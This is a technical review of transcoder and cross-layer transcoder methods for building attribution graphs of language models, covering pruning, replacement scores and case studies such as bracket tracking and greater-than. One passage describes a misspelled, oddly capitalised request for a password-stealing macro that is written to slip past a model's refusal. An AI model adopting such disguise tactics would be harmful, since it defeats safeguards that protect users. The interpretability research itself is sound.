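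The weights through the transcoders are constant, which they call edge invariance. If a feature's main contributor on one prompt is also active on another, they expect the feature to fire again unless something with a negative edge to it is active too. The graph is linear because the transcoders replace the MLP layers, but the replacement is imperfect. In layer 0, the transcoder explains 94% of the variance in the MLP output with about 20 active features. In layers 4 to 8, it explains only 73–74% with 76 to 90 active features, which leaves about a quarter of the variance to error nodes.

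Even one prompt activates far too many features to inspect by hand. To prune the graph, Ge and colleagues first delete all the error nodes. Like Udell, they then score each remaining node by multiplying its activation by a gradient, here the gradient of a chosen target such as a logit.

The usual procedure computes every node's score and then removes nodes scoring below a threshold τ. Hierarchical Attribution instead works backwards from the target and applies the threshold along the way. When a node's score is too low, the algorithm immediately sets its gradient to zero, so effects that pass through it don't count towards the scores of earlier nodes.

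Suppose feature A acts on the target only through 100 intermediate features that each contribute 0.05, and τ is 0.1. The usual procedure gives A a score of 5 and keeps it, but deletes all 100 features that carried its effect. Hierarchical Attribution deletes A as well. The resulting graph is consistent but has lost a total effect of 5. On 20 prompts of the "Mary and John" type, Hierarchical Attribution recovered more of the correct name's logit than the usual procedure at the same number of nodes.

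Linearity also makes it easy to check how much a pruned graph explains. The ReLU leaves an active node's input unchanged, so the node's activation equals the weighted sum of its inputs. Repeatedly replacing each input with the weighted sum of its own inputs expresses the target's activation as a sum of scores for the leaf nodes, which have no incoming edges. This sum is exact only if biases count as leaves. Adding up the leaf scores after pruning gives the share of the target's activation that comes through the remaining paths. This doesn't require running the model again, so backup heads cannot compensate as they do after an ablation. But the sum assumes that the same nodes are active as in the full graph. Running the pruned graph alone could give a different answer, because a node that lost enough of its input would switch off.

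### The bracket circuit

The clearest example from Ge and colleagues is a feature in the output of attention layer 1 that is active inside square brackets, and more active when the brackets are nested. They traced its inputs on text such as "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4". The main contributor, a feature from the first MLP layer that detects an opening bracket, supplied 104.1% of the in-bracket feature's activation at the token "1", 102.6% at "2" and 314.2% at "3".

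Shares above 100% are possible because other inputs are negative. At "3", the inner bracket has just closed, and the remaining inputs must add up to −214.2%. Most of the suppression comes from a feature that detects a closing bracket. The circuit tracks brackets by adding a positive contribution for each opening bracket and a negative one for each closing bracket. On average, 83.8% of the opening-bracket contribution travels through a single attention head. This head attends to brackets whatever the current token is, and its attention to an opening bracket fades as the text goes on, so nearer brackets contribute more.

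Ge and colleagues found this circuit by inspecting direct contributions. Hierarchical Attribution as they define it would have missed half the circuit. Because τ is positive, the algorithm deletes every node with a negative score, including the closing-bracket feature.

Other features have less compact explanations. One predicts the "M" when "WebM" appears a second time. A single feature for the letter "M" accounts for 35.0% of its activation and the next seven for another 33.0%, so about a third comes from elsewhere.

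### Testing against known features

None of these results can show whether transcoder features are the parts the MLP layer uses, because nobody knows what those parts are in GPT-2 small. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a language model in which those parts are known. The five-layer model was trained on short children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active fire on any token, so the layer's output is always a sum of eight known vectors. The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. Short descriptions of them predicted their activity with 86.6% accuracy, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss.

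Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder and an SAE on the middle layer, each with 8,192 features and eight active at a time. The transcoder's normalised error was 0.01 and the SAE's was 0.038. They measured recovery by finding the decoder vector closest to each neuron's output vector and averaging the cosine similarities, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The transcoder scored 0.709 and the SAE 0.465. The transcoder also did better with four or 16 active features and with two other ways of enforcing sparsity.

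The SAE's decoder could have held exactly the 8,192 true vectors, but training produced others that reconstruct the output almost as well. Low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the true vectors. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a transcoder has less freedom to learn other vectors because it must reproduce the layer's output from the layer's input.

But the transcoder did not recover the true features either. The average cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees, and the average for encoder vectors was 0.564, or 56 degrees. Some features may match far better than others. An edge weight is the product of one decoder vector and one encoder vector, so errors of this size could change it a great deal. The experiment replaced only one layer and did not compare any learned edges with true ones.

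A test like this can show that a method fails under favourable conditions, or that one method does better than another when a sparse set of true features exists. It cannot show that GPT-2 small has such a set. The true features here are neurons that the model learned, rather than features the researchers designed, and it learned them under the same kind of strict limit on activity that a transcoder imposes.

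*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared transcoder features with the MLP's own neurons, using 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In late layers, about half of the active features were close copies of single neurons, with similar input and output weights. These copies were also the most reliable features. Two transcoders of a million features each, trained from different random starting points, had only about 22,000 features in common, and nearly half of those were copies of neurons. The other features contributed little to matching the layer's derivatives. If a feature disappears on retraining, the exact weight of an edge to it describes the training run more than the model.

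This raises the question of whether the replacement is necessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found that neuron circuits for subject-verb agreement in Gemma 2 models came close to SAE circuits in size and faithfulness. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons and trained a linear correction to their output. This matched the original model's predictions better than transcoders did, but transcoders were better at reconstructing the MLP output and representing specific phrases. For 75.6% of 1,500 two-word phrases, the example that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature contained the phrase. For neurons, the figure was close to zero. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far, if at all, the original model represents such features.

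## Cross-layer transcoders and the graph of one prompt

When every MLP layer has its own transcoder, the same feature often turns up in one layer after another. In a small 18-layer research model at Anthropic, for example, the graph for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" contained a seven-step path made up entirely of features for Copenhagen. *Circuit Tracing*, which Anthropic published in March 2025, shortens such chains with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features can write to many layers.

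### Writing to every later layer

A CLT has one group of features for each layer of the model. If x_ℓ is the residual stream that MLP layer ℓ reads and y_ℓ is that layer's output, the CLT computes

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec,k→ℓ a_k

The first equation gives the activations of the features at layer ℓ. It resembles an ordinary transcoder's encoder, except that JumpReLU sets a value to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. The second equation reconstructs the MLP output at layer ℓ from the features at that layer and all earlier layers. A feature at the first of GPT-2 small's 12 layers therefore has 12 decoder vectors, one for each MLP output it helps reconstruct, while a feature at the last layer has only one.

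Training minimises the reconstruction error at all layers together, plus a sparsity penalty:

loss = Σ_ℓ ||ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ||² + λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ||W_dec,i|| · a_i)

The inner sum runs over the features i of layer ℓ, and ||W_dec,i|| is the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors joined end to end. Without this factor, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the CLT's activations and lengthening its decoder vectors to compensate. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a feature adds 0.995 to the sum if the quantity inside the tanh is 3, and practically 1 if it is 30. The penalty therefore comes close to counting active features, whereas the penalty in the earlier SAEs and transcoders is larger for a strongly active feature than for a weakly active one.

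The number of active features is still hard to predict from λ. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained a JumpReLU CLT on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with a different penalty, designed to reach a chosen number of active features. The count stalled above the target, at 452 features per token, and 41.2% of the features had stopped firing. Keeping exactly the 360 strongest features per token across all 36 layers instead cut the unexplained variance from 32.2% to 27.1%. Most of the middle layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct, received 12 to 14 of these features, and the last layer received fewer than one on average.

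Ameisen and colleagues give a reason to expect chains of near-identical features in ordinary transcoders. In GPT-2 and several other models, the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer, and normalisation divides by that norm. Information written early therefore fades unless later layers write it again. Separate transcoders need a new feature each time this happens, whereas a CLT can attribute all the rewriting to the feature that started the chain. In the Copenhagen example, the average path from a token to a logit is 2.3 steps long with a CLT and 3.7 with separate transcoders. A CLT also reduces the risk that one missing feature will break a long chain and make its origin untraceable.

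But the shorter path doesn't match the original network's structure. In GPT-2 small, the ninth MLP layer computes its output only from its input at that layer. A CLT can attribute part of that output directly to a feature at the first layer, regardless of what the layers in between computed. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the risk in their own example, where the graph from separate transcoders shows features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another over several layers, but the CLT's graph does not. If the original model does work that way, the CLT's graph misrepresents the mechanism.

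CLTs are also large. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* used one with 49,152 features at each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers. That takes 12 encoder matrices and 78 decoder matrices, or about 3.4 billion weights, 27 times as many as the model has. For Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT would take about 3,800 hours on a single H100 processor. The tools have since improved. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained one for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model in 17 hours on eight H100s. Even so, in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) name only three follow-up studies with CLTs, including Goodfire's.

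### The replacement model and its local version

There are two ways to put a trained CLT in place of the MLP layers, and they support very different claims.

In the replacement model, the CLT's reconstruction ŷ_ℓ replaces the MLP output at each layer ℓ, and the attention layers run as usual. After the first layer, the CLT reads activations altered by its own earlier errors. It wasn't trained on such inputs, so errors can build up from layer to layer. The replacement model runs on any prompt, but its predictions often differ from the original model's.

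The local replacement model is built for one prompt. The researchers first run the original model on the prompt and record every head's attention weights, every normalisation factor, and the error e_ℓ = y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ at each layer and token position. The local model treats all three as constants. It uses the recorded attention weights and normalisation factors instead of recomputing them, and adds e_ℓ to the CLT's output. It also keeps the linear maps that determine what attention heads carry. Only the feature activations can still respond nonlinearly to a change, because each has to pass its JumpReLU threshold.

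On its own prompt, the local model matches every activation and logit of the original exactly. Both models begin with the same token and position vectors. The first attention layer uses the recorded weights, so its output is the same in both models, and so is the input to the first MLP layer. The CLT turns this input into ŷ_1, and adding e_1 gives ŷ_1 + (y_1 − ŷ_1) = y_1, the original output. The second layer therefore receives the same input in both models, and the same argument applies at each layer up to the logits.

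This argument holds even if ŷ_ℓ is a poor reconstruction. A CLT with random weights would match exactly, and so would one with no active features, because e_ℓ would then be the whole MLP output. The match is therefore not evidence that the features take part in the model's computation.

The local model's match with the original model also holds only for the prompt on which the errors were recorded. Suppose one number in an MLP output is 5 and the CLT predicts 3, so the recorded error is 2. If a word in the prompt is then changed, the original MLP might give 1 while the CLT predicts 3.5. The local model still adds the old error, so it gives 5.5 instead of 1.

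Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and departs from it further away. This slightly overstates how closely the local model matches the original, because a first-order Taylor approximation matches the function's slope at the point as well as its value, whereas adding back an error guarantees only the value. Even a tiny change to one feature could affect the local and original models differently, so the researchers also perturb features in the original model to test what the graph implies.

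### Nodes and edges

The attribution graph maps the local replacement model on its prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the features active at each position, the recorded errors and the most likely next tokens.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) applies the same procedure to Qwen models with per-layer transcoders. It includes enough output tokens to cover 95% of the model's probability, up to ten tokens. Token and error nodes have no incoming edges.

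The edge from a feature s to a later node t has the weight

edge(s→t) = a_s w_st, with w_st = Σ_ℓ d_s,ℓ · (J_ℓ e_t)

Here a_s is the activation of s, d_s,ℓ is the decoder vector s uses to write to layer ℓ, and e_t is the encoder vector of t. For an output node, the token's unembedding vector replaces e_t. The sum runs from the layer of s to the last layer before t reads the stream. The matrix J_ℓ accounts for all routes from s to t that avoid other features, either along the residual stream or through attention heads with their recorded weights.

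Suppose s is a feature at layer 2 and t reads the stream at layer 5, at the same token position. If we ignore attention heads, J_ℓ leaves e_t unchanged, and w_st is a virtual weight of the kind Dunefsky and colleagues derived, summed over several decoder vectors. If the decoder vectors of s for layers 2, 3 and 4 have dot products of 0.4, 0.3 and −0.1 with e_t, then w_st is 0.6. If s has an activation of 5, the edge has a weight of 3. What s writes to layer 5 and beyond can't affect t, because t reads the stream before those writes are added. Attention heads would add terms that hold only for the attention weights on this prompt.

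As in the linear graphs of Ge and colleagues, the weights of a feature's incoming edges sum exactly to its input before the nonlinearity, which here is a JumpReLU. This holds only in the local replacement model, and the edges omit any effect a feature has by changing where a head attends.

For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to features that promote that word's initial in the right place, and these lead to features that promote "DAG". The word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by affecting attention.

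Computing the edges takes one backward pass through the model for each target node. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* does this only for the 7,500 most influential features, so each prompt takes from a few seconds to a minute or two.

### Influence and pruning

About a hundred features are active at each token position, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues calculate how much each node influences the output along all paths, including indirect ones. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges so that those entering each node add up to 1. The results form a matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source. A² then holds the strengths of all two-step paths, A³ those of all three-step paths, and so on. The total is

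B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. Edges only run forwards, so no path goes on for ever and the powers of A eventually become zero. Multiplying I + A + A² + … by I − A cancels every term except I, which gives the formula on the right.

In a small invented graph, a token supplies all the input to feature F1. Feature F2 receives +6 from F1 and −2 from an error node. The output logit receives +4 from F1 and +6 from F2. After rescaling, F2 gets 0.75 of its input from F1 and 0.25 from the error node, while the logit gets 0.4 from F1 and 0.6 from F2. F1's influence on the logit is 0.4 directly plus 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 through F2, for a total of 0.85. The error node's influence on the logit is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15.

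Two scores measure how much of such a graph the features account for. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that starts from tokens rather than errors, here 0.85. The completeness score, here about 0.94, is the share of a node's input that comes from sources other than errors, averaged over all nodes with more weight on the more influential ones. Draye and colleagues show a GPT-2 graph for 'The opposite of "large" is' with a replacement score of 0.77.

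The replacement score falls quickly as paths get longer. If 80% of every node's input came from known sources, 64% would be accounted for after two steps, but only 41% after four. This may help explain a difference between two graphs from the 18-layer model, both for a sentence that ends in "telephone". The graph built with a CLT and the one built with separate transcoders have almost the same completeness, 0.80 and 0.78, but their replacement scores are 0.61 and 0.37.

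Pruning then works in two stages. The algorithm ranks the nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the smallest set that accounts for a chosen share of the total, 80% by default. Next it scores each remaining edge by its rescaled weight times the influence of its target, and keeps the top edges that account for 98% of the total. Typically this leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. For one acronym prompt, *Circuit Tracing* gives the results at four thresholds, with pruned nodes counted as errors:

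| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The 28 nodes added between the last two rows raise completeness by 0.12, while the 99 added between the first two raise it by only 0.04. Even the largest of these four graphs leaves 13% of the weighted input unexplained.

Because the score uses absolute values, a node that strongly suppresses another counts as influential. This is an advantage over the Hierarchical Attribution of Ge and colleagues, which would have deleted the feature that detects closing brackets because its effect was negative. But the score loses the sign, so it doesn't show whether the error node in the small example pushes F2 down or up. Two large inputs that cancel out also both count as important. Influence is a share of the total and has no fixed relation to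 a change in the logits, so a low score for a discarded node doesn't limit how large that node's effect could be.

### The greater-than task in GPT-2 small

Researchers have studied one behaviour of GPT-2 small using neurons, ordinary transcoders and a cross-layer transcoder. The model reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and has to continue it with a two-digit number greater than 32.

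Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, scored the model by adding the probabilities of all years after the start year and subtracting those of all other two-digit years. The average score over 10,000 sentences was 81.7%. To locate the computation, they gave selected components a version of the sentence in which the start year ended in 01, and measured how far the score fell. A few attention heads bring the start year to the last token position, where MLP layers 8 to 11 (counting from 0) raise the probability of later years. When only this circuit received the real sentence and the rest of the model received the 01 version, the score was still 72.7%.

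They then examined the 3,072 neurons of MLP layer 10 and found that most did not matter for the task. No neuron could compute "greater than" by itself, because a neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. Its direct effects on the logits of the years 00 to 99 therefore always have the same shape, but the right shape depends on the start year. The outputs of the ten most important neurons add up to a rough version of the comparison.

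Hanna and colleagues could not tell whether the circuit does arithmetic or looks up a memorised table. GPT-2 small also uses the circuit where it shouldn't. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", it predicts a later year when the answer should be an earlier one.

Dunefsky and colleagues replaced MLP layer 10 with a transcoder and ran it on all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17". They ranked the features by how much their activations varied across the prompts. The top three each fire on a range of start years and raise the logits of the years that follow. The fixed weights independently support this reading. They traced the strongest connections back through head 1 of layer 9, one of the heads in Hanna and colleagues' circuit, to features in the first MLP layer, many of which respond to two-digit numbers. Only 100 tokens in a vocabulary of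 over 50,000 are two-digit numbers, so this is unlikely to be a coincidence.

They also compared transcoder features with neurons by keeping only the top few of each and setting the rest to zero. With fewer than 24 units, the features did better on Hanna and colleagues' score. Adding the 24th feature sharply lowered the transcoder's score. That feature raises all the years about equally, so it contributes nothing to the comparison. Without it, a handful of features recovers most of the original performance, and matching them takes many more neurons, but the transcoder still falls short of the original layer. The researchers also identified the harmful feature by looking at the results, and someone using the transcoder on an unfamiliar task would not know which feature to remove.

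Goodfire built an attribution graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". The company's CLT has 589,824 features, of which an average of 79 are active per token, and it uses ReLU instead of JumpReLU. In the graph, a dense group of features leads from the token "11" to the last position. For each of the ten most likely next tokens, the researchers took the 16 features with the strongest edges to it. They then ran about 100 prompts with different start years and calculated how much each feature raised or lowered the logit of every possible end year.

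Some of the results resemble the earlier ones. The feature with the strongest edge to "18", at layer 8, fires in ordinary text before the larger years in passages full of dates, including one in Roman numerals. But in the year prompts it promotes numbers above 12, especially those above 60, almost regardless of the start year, so it would promote 62 even after 1790. Another feature is active only for start years from 06 to 14 and promotes end years between 10 and about 30. A third affects the logits only when the start year is 11, which looks more like a table lookup than a comparison.

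Other features have no clear counterpart in Hanna and colleagues' account. One is active for odd start years and promotes even end years. In ordinary text it fires just before the second half of a contrast, as in "pros and cons", and it has the sixth-largest influence on the logit of "20". Another promotes multiples of five, and a third responds mainly to start years ending in 1 and promotes end years ending in 2. One influential feature works against the task by promoting small numbers and suppressing large ones. Goodfire's researchers picked these examples by hand for their clear or interesting patterns, so they don't show how common each type is.

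The studies may differ partly because they measured different things. Hanna and colleagues judged a neuron by its effect on the gap in probability between later and earlier years. A neuron that shifted probability from 19 to 20 after "1711" would leave that gap unchanged, so their method would have missed it. Goodfire traced the logits of particular years, which a preference for even or round numbers does affect. If so, the two accounts are compatible, and the CLT graph covers more of what determines the exact answer.

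Goodfire's researchers also offer less favourable explanations. They chose features from one prompt, and averaging over many prompts might have removed some of the distracting features. The calculation of a feature's effect on the logits treats each feature in isolation, and researchers developed and tested it on ordinary transformer components, which write to the stream only once. Either problem might explain why the feature behind "18" seems to depend on the dates around it in ordinary text but hardly at all on the start year in the test prompts.

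The narrow features also make it harder to find a rule that covers every start year. Goodfire's researchers suppose that many similar features exist for other years, but a graph for the 1711 prompt can contain only features active on that prompt. For a war that began in 1745, the feature restricted to start years from 06 to 14 would be inactive, and other features would have to produce the answer.

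## How much of the model's behaviour the replacement reproduces

A local replacement model always gives the same output as the original on the prompt it was built for, because the recorded errors supply whatever the features miss. To measure how much the features account for, researchers can remove the errors and compare the full replacement model's predictions with the original's, or keep the errors and calculate how much of the attribution graph depends on them. The two methods can give very different results, even for the same transcoder.

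### Comparing predictions and activations

The simplest measure is top-token agreement, the share of positions where both models give the highest probability to the same next token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence takes the other tokens into account as well:

KL = Σ p(t) ln(p(t) / q(t))

Here p(t) is the probability the original model gives to token t, q(t) is the probability the replacement gives to it, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The KL divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical.

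Suppose the original gives two tokens probabilities of 51% and 49%, and the replacement swaps the two probabilities. The models disagree on the top token, but the KL divergence is only 0.0008. Now suppose the original gives one token 99% and the replacement gives it 40%, spreading the rest thinly over many other tokens in the same proportions as the original. The models agree on the top token, but the KL divergence is 0.86.

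Neither measure is sensitive to rare tokens. If the original gives a forbidden token a probability of one in a million and the replacement gives it one in a billion, the replacement's logit for that token is about 6.9 too low relative to the others. This error has no effect on top-token agreement and adds less than 0.00001 to the KL divergence. So even if a replacement does very well on both measures, the original could exceed a ceiling on the forbidden token's logit that was calculated from the replacement.

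Reconstruction error compares activations instead of predictions. Researchers usually report it as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = E||y − ŷ||² / E||y − ȳ||²

where y is an MLP layer's output, ŷ the reconstruction, ȳ the layer's average output, and E an average over tokens. A perfect reconstruction has an FVU of 0, and a replacement that always outputs the average has an FVU of 1. Researchers normally compute it on the original model's activations, so it leaves out the errors that accumulate when replaced layers feed one another. It also counts an error in every direction equally, although some directions affect the logits far more than others.

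### Scoring the graph

The replacement score can be low even when most of the output's direct input comes from features. Suppose the output gets 0.8 of its input from a feature and 0.2 from an error node, and the feature gets half its input from a token and half from a second error node. Only the path from the token through the feature avoids the error nodes, so the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The remaining 0.6 of the influence starts at the error nodes.

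Zhuo and colleagues write the completeness score as

completeness = Σ B_v f_v / Σ B_v

where f_v is the share of node v's input that comes directly from something other than an error, and B_v is the node's influence on the output, with the output itself counted at 1. In the example this gives (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.8) = 0.67. The output gets full credit for the 0.8 it receives from the feature, even though half of the feature's own input is unexplained. Completeness scores are therefore usually much higher than replacement scores, and a figure for one says little about the other.

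Neither score determines whether the replacement model would make the right prediction. Suppose the output is a logit of 10, of which the feature contributes 8 and the error node 2. Without the two error nodes, the feature has half its usual activation and contributes 4, so the logit falls to 4. The prediction stays the same if the strongest rival token's logit also falls, from 6 to 3, but changes if that logit stays at 6. If half the usual input is too little to pass the feature's JumpReLU threshold, the output logit falls to 0. The replacement score is 0.4 in all three cases.

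### Results so far

For its 18-layer research model, *Circuit Tracing* measured top-token agreement on randomly sampled text, but only for tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. This excludes tokens so predictable that almost any replacement would get them right. The largest CLT, with 10 million features, agreed with the original on half of the remaining tokens. Goodfire reports a "token accuracy" of 59% for its GPT-2 small CLT and calls this consistent with Anthropic's results, but does not describe the test text or say whether it excluded easy tokens.

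Draye and colleagues give approximate results for CLTs trained with their CLT-Forge library on GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Zhuo and colleagues average the graph scores for their Cross-Layer TopK method over 100 prompts, chosen by rules much like Anthropic's. Under these rules, the Qwen model had to predict the next token correctly, but with a probability below about 82%, and the token had to be fairly rare and absent from the prompt.

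| Source and model | Features active per token | Text used for agreement or graph scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Circuit Tracing*, 18-layer model | 88 | Easy tokens excluded | 50% top-token agreement; reconstruction error about 11.5% |
| Goodfire, GPT-2 small | 79 | Not described | 59% token accuracy |
| Draye and colleagues, GPT-2 and Llama 1B | Not given | Not described | Reconstruction error about 20–30%; replacement about 0.8; completeness about 0.95 |
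| Zhuo and colleagues, Qwen 8B | 360 | 100 prompts, easy tokens excluded | Reconstruction error 27.1%; replacement 0.617; completeness 0.902 |

Other published scores, such as those for 'The opposite of "large" is' and Anthropic's "telephone" sentence, each come from a single prompt, so they can't be taken as typical. Anthropic also averaged its graph scores over 260 prompts. The biggest improvement came from replacing per-layer transcoders with cross-layer ones, and adding features helped less as dictionaries grew.

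The results in the table can't be ranked against each other, because the tests may have used different kinds of text. Suppose 40% of the tokens in ordinary text are easy, and a replacement gets 95% of those right but only 50% of the others. Its agreement would be 68% on unfiltered text and 50% on Anthropic's kind of test, which excludes the easy tokens. If Goodfire used unfiltered text, its 59% might be the weaker result.

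Reconstruction error also differs between models. Anthropic's largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its commercial models, had three times as many features as the one for the 18-layer model, with 235 active per token. But its reconstruction error was 21.7%, almost twice as high.

Comparisons within one study are more informative. On the same 100 prompts, with 360 active features per token, Zhuo and colleagues got a replacement score of 0.617 when the layers shared one budget and 0.577 when each layer had to use ten features. The completeness scores were almost the same, at 0.902 and 0.894.

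### When the measures disagree

In the same study, the JumpReLU CLT had the worst reconstruction of the MLP outputs among the four methods but the second-highest replacement score (0.589). Zhuo and colleagues attribute the high score to its larger number of active features, which give influence more paths around the error nodes. A replacement score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of active features.

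*The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), a collaboration across several laboratories led by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, found a sharper disagreement between the measures. The researchers fine-tuned skip transcoders for GPT-2 to match the original model's predictions with all the MLP layers replaced at once. The KL divergence improved from 0.33 to 0.20, but the FVU hardly changed, from 0.226 to 0.23, and the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705. The fine-tuning rewarded matching the final distribution regardless of how the transcoders did it, and the features ended up accounting for slightly less of the graph. The researchers acknowledge that giving more weight to reconstruction during fine-tuning might have avoided this.

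The linear term in a skip transcoder also lowers the reconstruction error, but in most of the collaboration's tests it did not raise the replacement score. The term passes on everything in the layer's input, including errors from earlier layers. All of this output can lower the reconstruction error, but only the part that originated in tokens and features counts towards the replacement score.

Across most designs, better reconstruction came with a higher replacement score, which is why researchers train on reconstruction and hope this improves the graphs. Draye and colleagues tried training directly on the replacement score but found the results unstable and noisy.

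### What the error nodes leave out

Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the graph shows their effects but not what caused them. *Circuit Tracing* calls the unexplained computation behind these nodes "dark matter" and attributes it partly to dictionaries too small to include a feature for every concept the model represents.

In one of Anthropic's examples, the model refuses a request for an Office macro that finds and steals passwords, in which the key words are misspelled and erratically capitalised. Features related to refusal are active where the answer begins, but almost all the nodes on the disguised words are error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to its source. They suggest that the CLT reconstructs this prompt badly because the prompt is so unlike ordinary text. People who want to get past a model's safeguards often write such prompts on purpose, so an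 average over ordinary text may overstate how much a graph would explain in the cases that matter most for safety. The problem also affects other prompts, and Lindsey and colleagues report that many graphs have too many error nodes to trace the important circuits at all.

The error also varies widely between layers, which an average doesn't show. When Zhuo and colleagues gave each layer of the Qwen model the same ten features, the FVU was 5–12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19, and below 4% in the last. Letting the layers share a total number of features reduced the error in those middle layers by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. A path from a token to the output often has to cross these layers, and if it ends at an error node there, it can't be traced any further, even when the average error is low.

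Larger dictionaries reduce the errors slowly. In dictionaries of 8,192 to 32,768 features per layer, each doubling of the size lowered the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) by about 11% of its value, and each doubling of the number of active features lowered it by about 9%. If the trend for dictionary size continued, halving the FVU would take about 76 times as many features.

An upper bound on a forbidden token's logit requires a bound on each remaining error node, because error nodes can raise the logit just as features can. An average such as the FVU does not provide these bounds.

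### Pruned neurons as a replacement

In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders with neurons from models with gated MLP layers. In these layers, a neuron's activation is the product of two linear projections of the residual stream, one of which first passes through a nonlinear function. The activation can be strongly positive or negative, so they treated each neuron as two units, one for each sign. At each layer they kept the most active units, typically 32 to 128 per token, and set the rest to zero.

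By itself this worked badly. In Gemma 3 4B, the KL divergence was high and the FVU was above 1, which is worse than always outputting the layer's average. This agrees with *Circuit Tracing*, where both kinds of transcoder clearly outperformed pruned neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski then added one trained linear map per layer:

ŷ = W y + b

where y is the output of the remaining neurons. W starts as the identity matrix, so at first it changes nothing, and training adjusts it to reduce both the FVU and the KL divergence. With this correction the neurons had a lower KL divergence than the transcoders, and the pattern held across the models tested. But their FVU remained substantially higher. Adding a linear term from the layer's input narrowed the gap in reconstruction without improving the KL divergence. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction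 but has no bearing on the model's behaviour.

The comparison favours the neurons because the linear map was trained partly on KL divergence, while transcoders are usually trained only for reconstruction and sparsity. In Lindsey and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, fine-tuning on KL divergence reduced that divergence by about 40%, so transcoders also trained on it might close some of the gap.

Over 30 prompts, graphs built from pruned neurons had lower replacement scores than graphs built from the Gemma Scope transcoders when 10 to 100 units were active, but not lower than graphs built from transcoders that keep a fixed number of features. If every neuron stays in the graph, there are no errors and the replacement score is 1.0, but the graph is as hard to read as the original layer. The score is therefore useful only for comparing graphs of similar sparsity whose nodes people can interpret equally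 well.

Neurons are more interpretable than their reputation suggests, at least when they are strongly active. Shabalin and Piotrowski ran an automated test of how easily a unit's examples can be told apart from others. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features on the examples with the highest activations, but scored lower when the examples came from the full range of activations. In all eight models compared, classifiers that read a single neuron did at least as well on average across 113 tasks as those that read a single transcoder feature. For Gemma 3 4B, the averages were 0.854 for neurons and 0.832 for transcoder features, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

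A sparse replacement can therefore predict much as the original model does without using learned features. The case for using them as nodes has to rest on their other benefits. They give readers labels that stay accurate even when a feature is weakly active, and some features represent specific phrases. They also simplify the edges, because a transcoder feature has one encoder vector and its input is therefore an exact weighted sum of earlier contributions. A gated neuron multiplies two such sums, so Shabalin and Piotrowski can treat it as having a single input direction only approximately, when its activation is large.

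GPT-2 small has ordinary neurons with one input direction each, so this last advantage is smaller there. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test GPT-2 small. In the greater-than task, a few transcoder features did better than the same number of GPT-2 small's neurons, but those neurons had no trained linear map to correct their output.

The nodes could also come from the model's weights. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into many simple pieces. The method trains the pieces so that only a few are needed on any input, and checks this during training by removing the others in the combinations most likely to damage the output. The pieces and a remainder term add up to the original weights, so keeping all of them reproduces the original model exactly. Bushnaq and colleagues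 report a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction than that of per-layer or cross-layer transcoders trained in the standard way. Their method was also less sensitive than methods trained directly on the final output to a change in how the replacement was run during evaluation.

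## Whether the replacement works by the same steps

A replacement model that matched GPT-2 small on every token of a test set could still compute its answers differently. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares the problem to sorting. Many algorithms can sort a list, and the sorted list doesn't show which one produced it.

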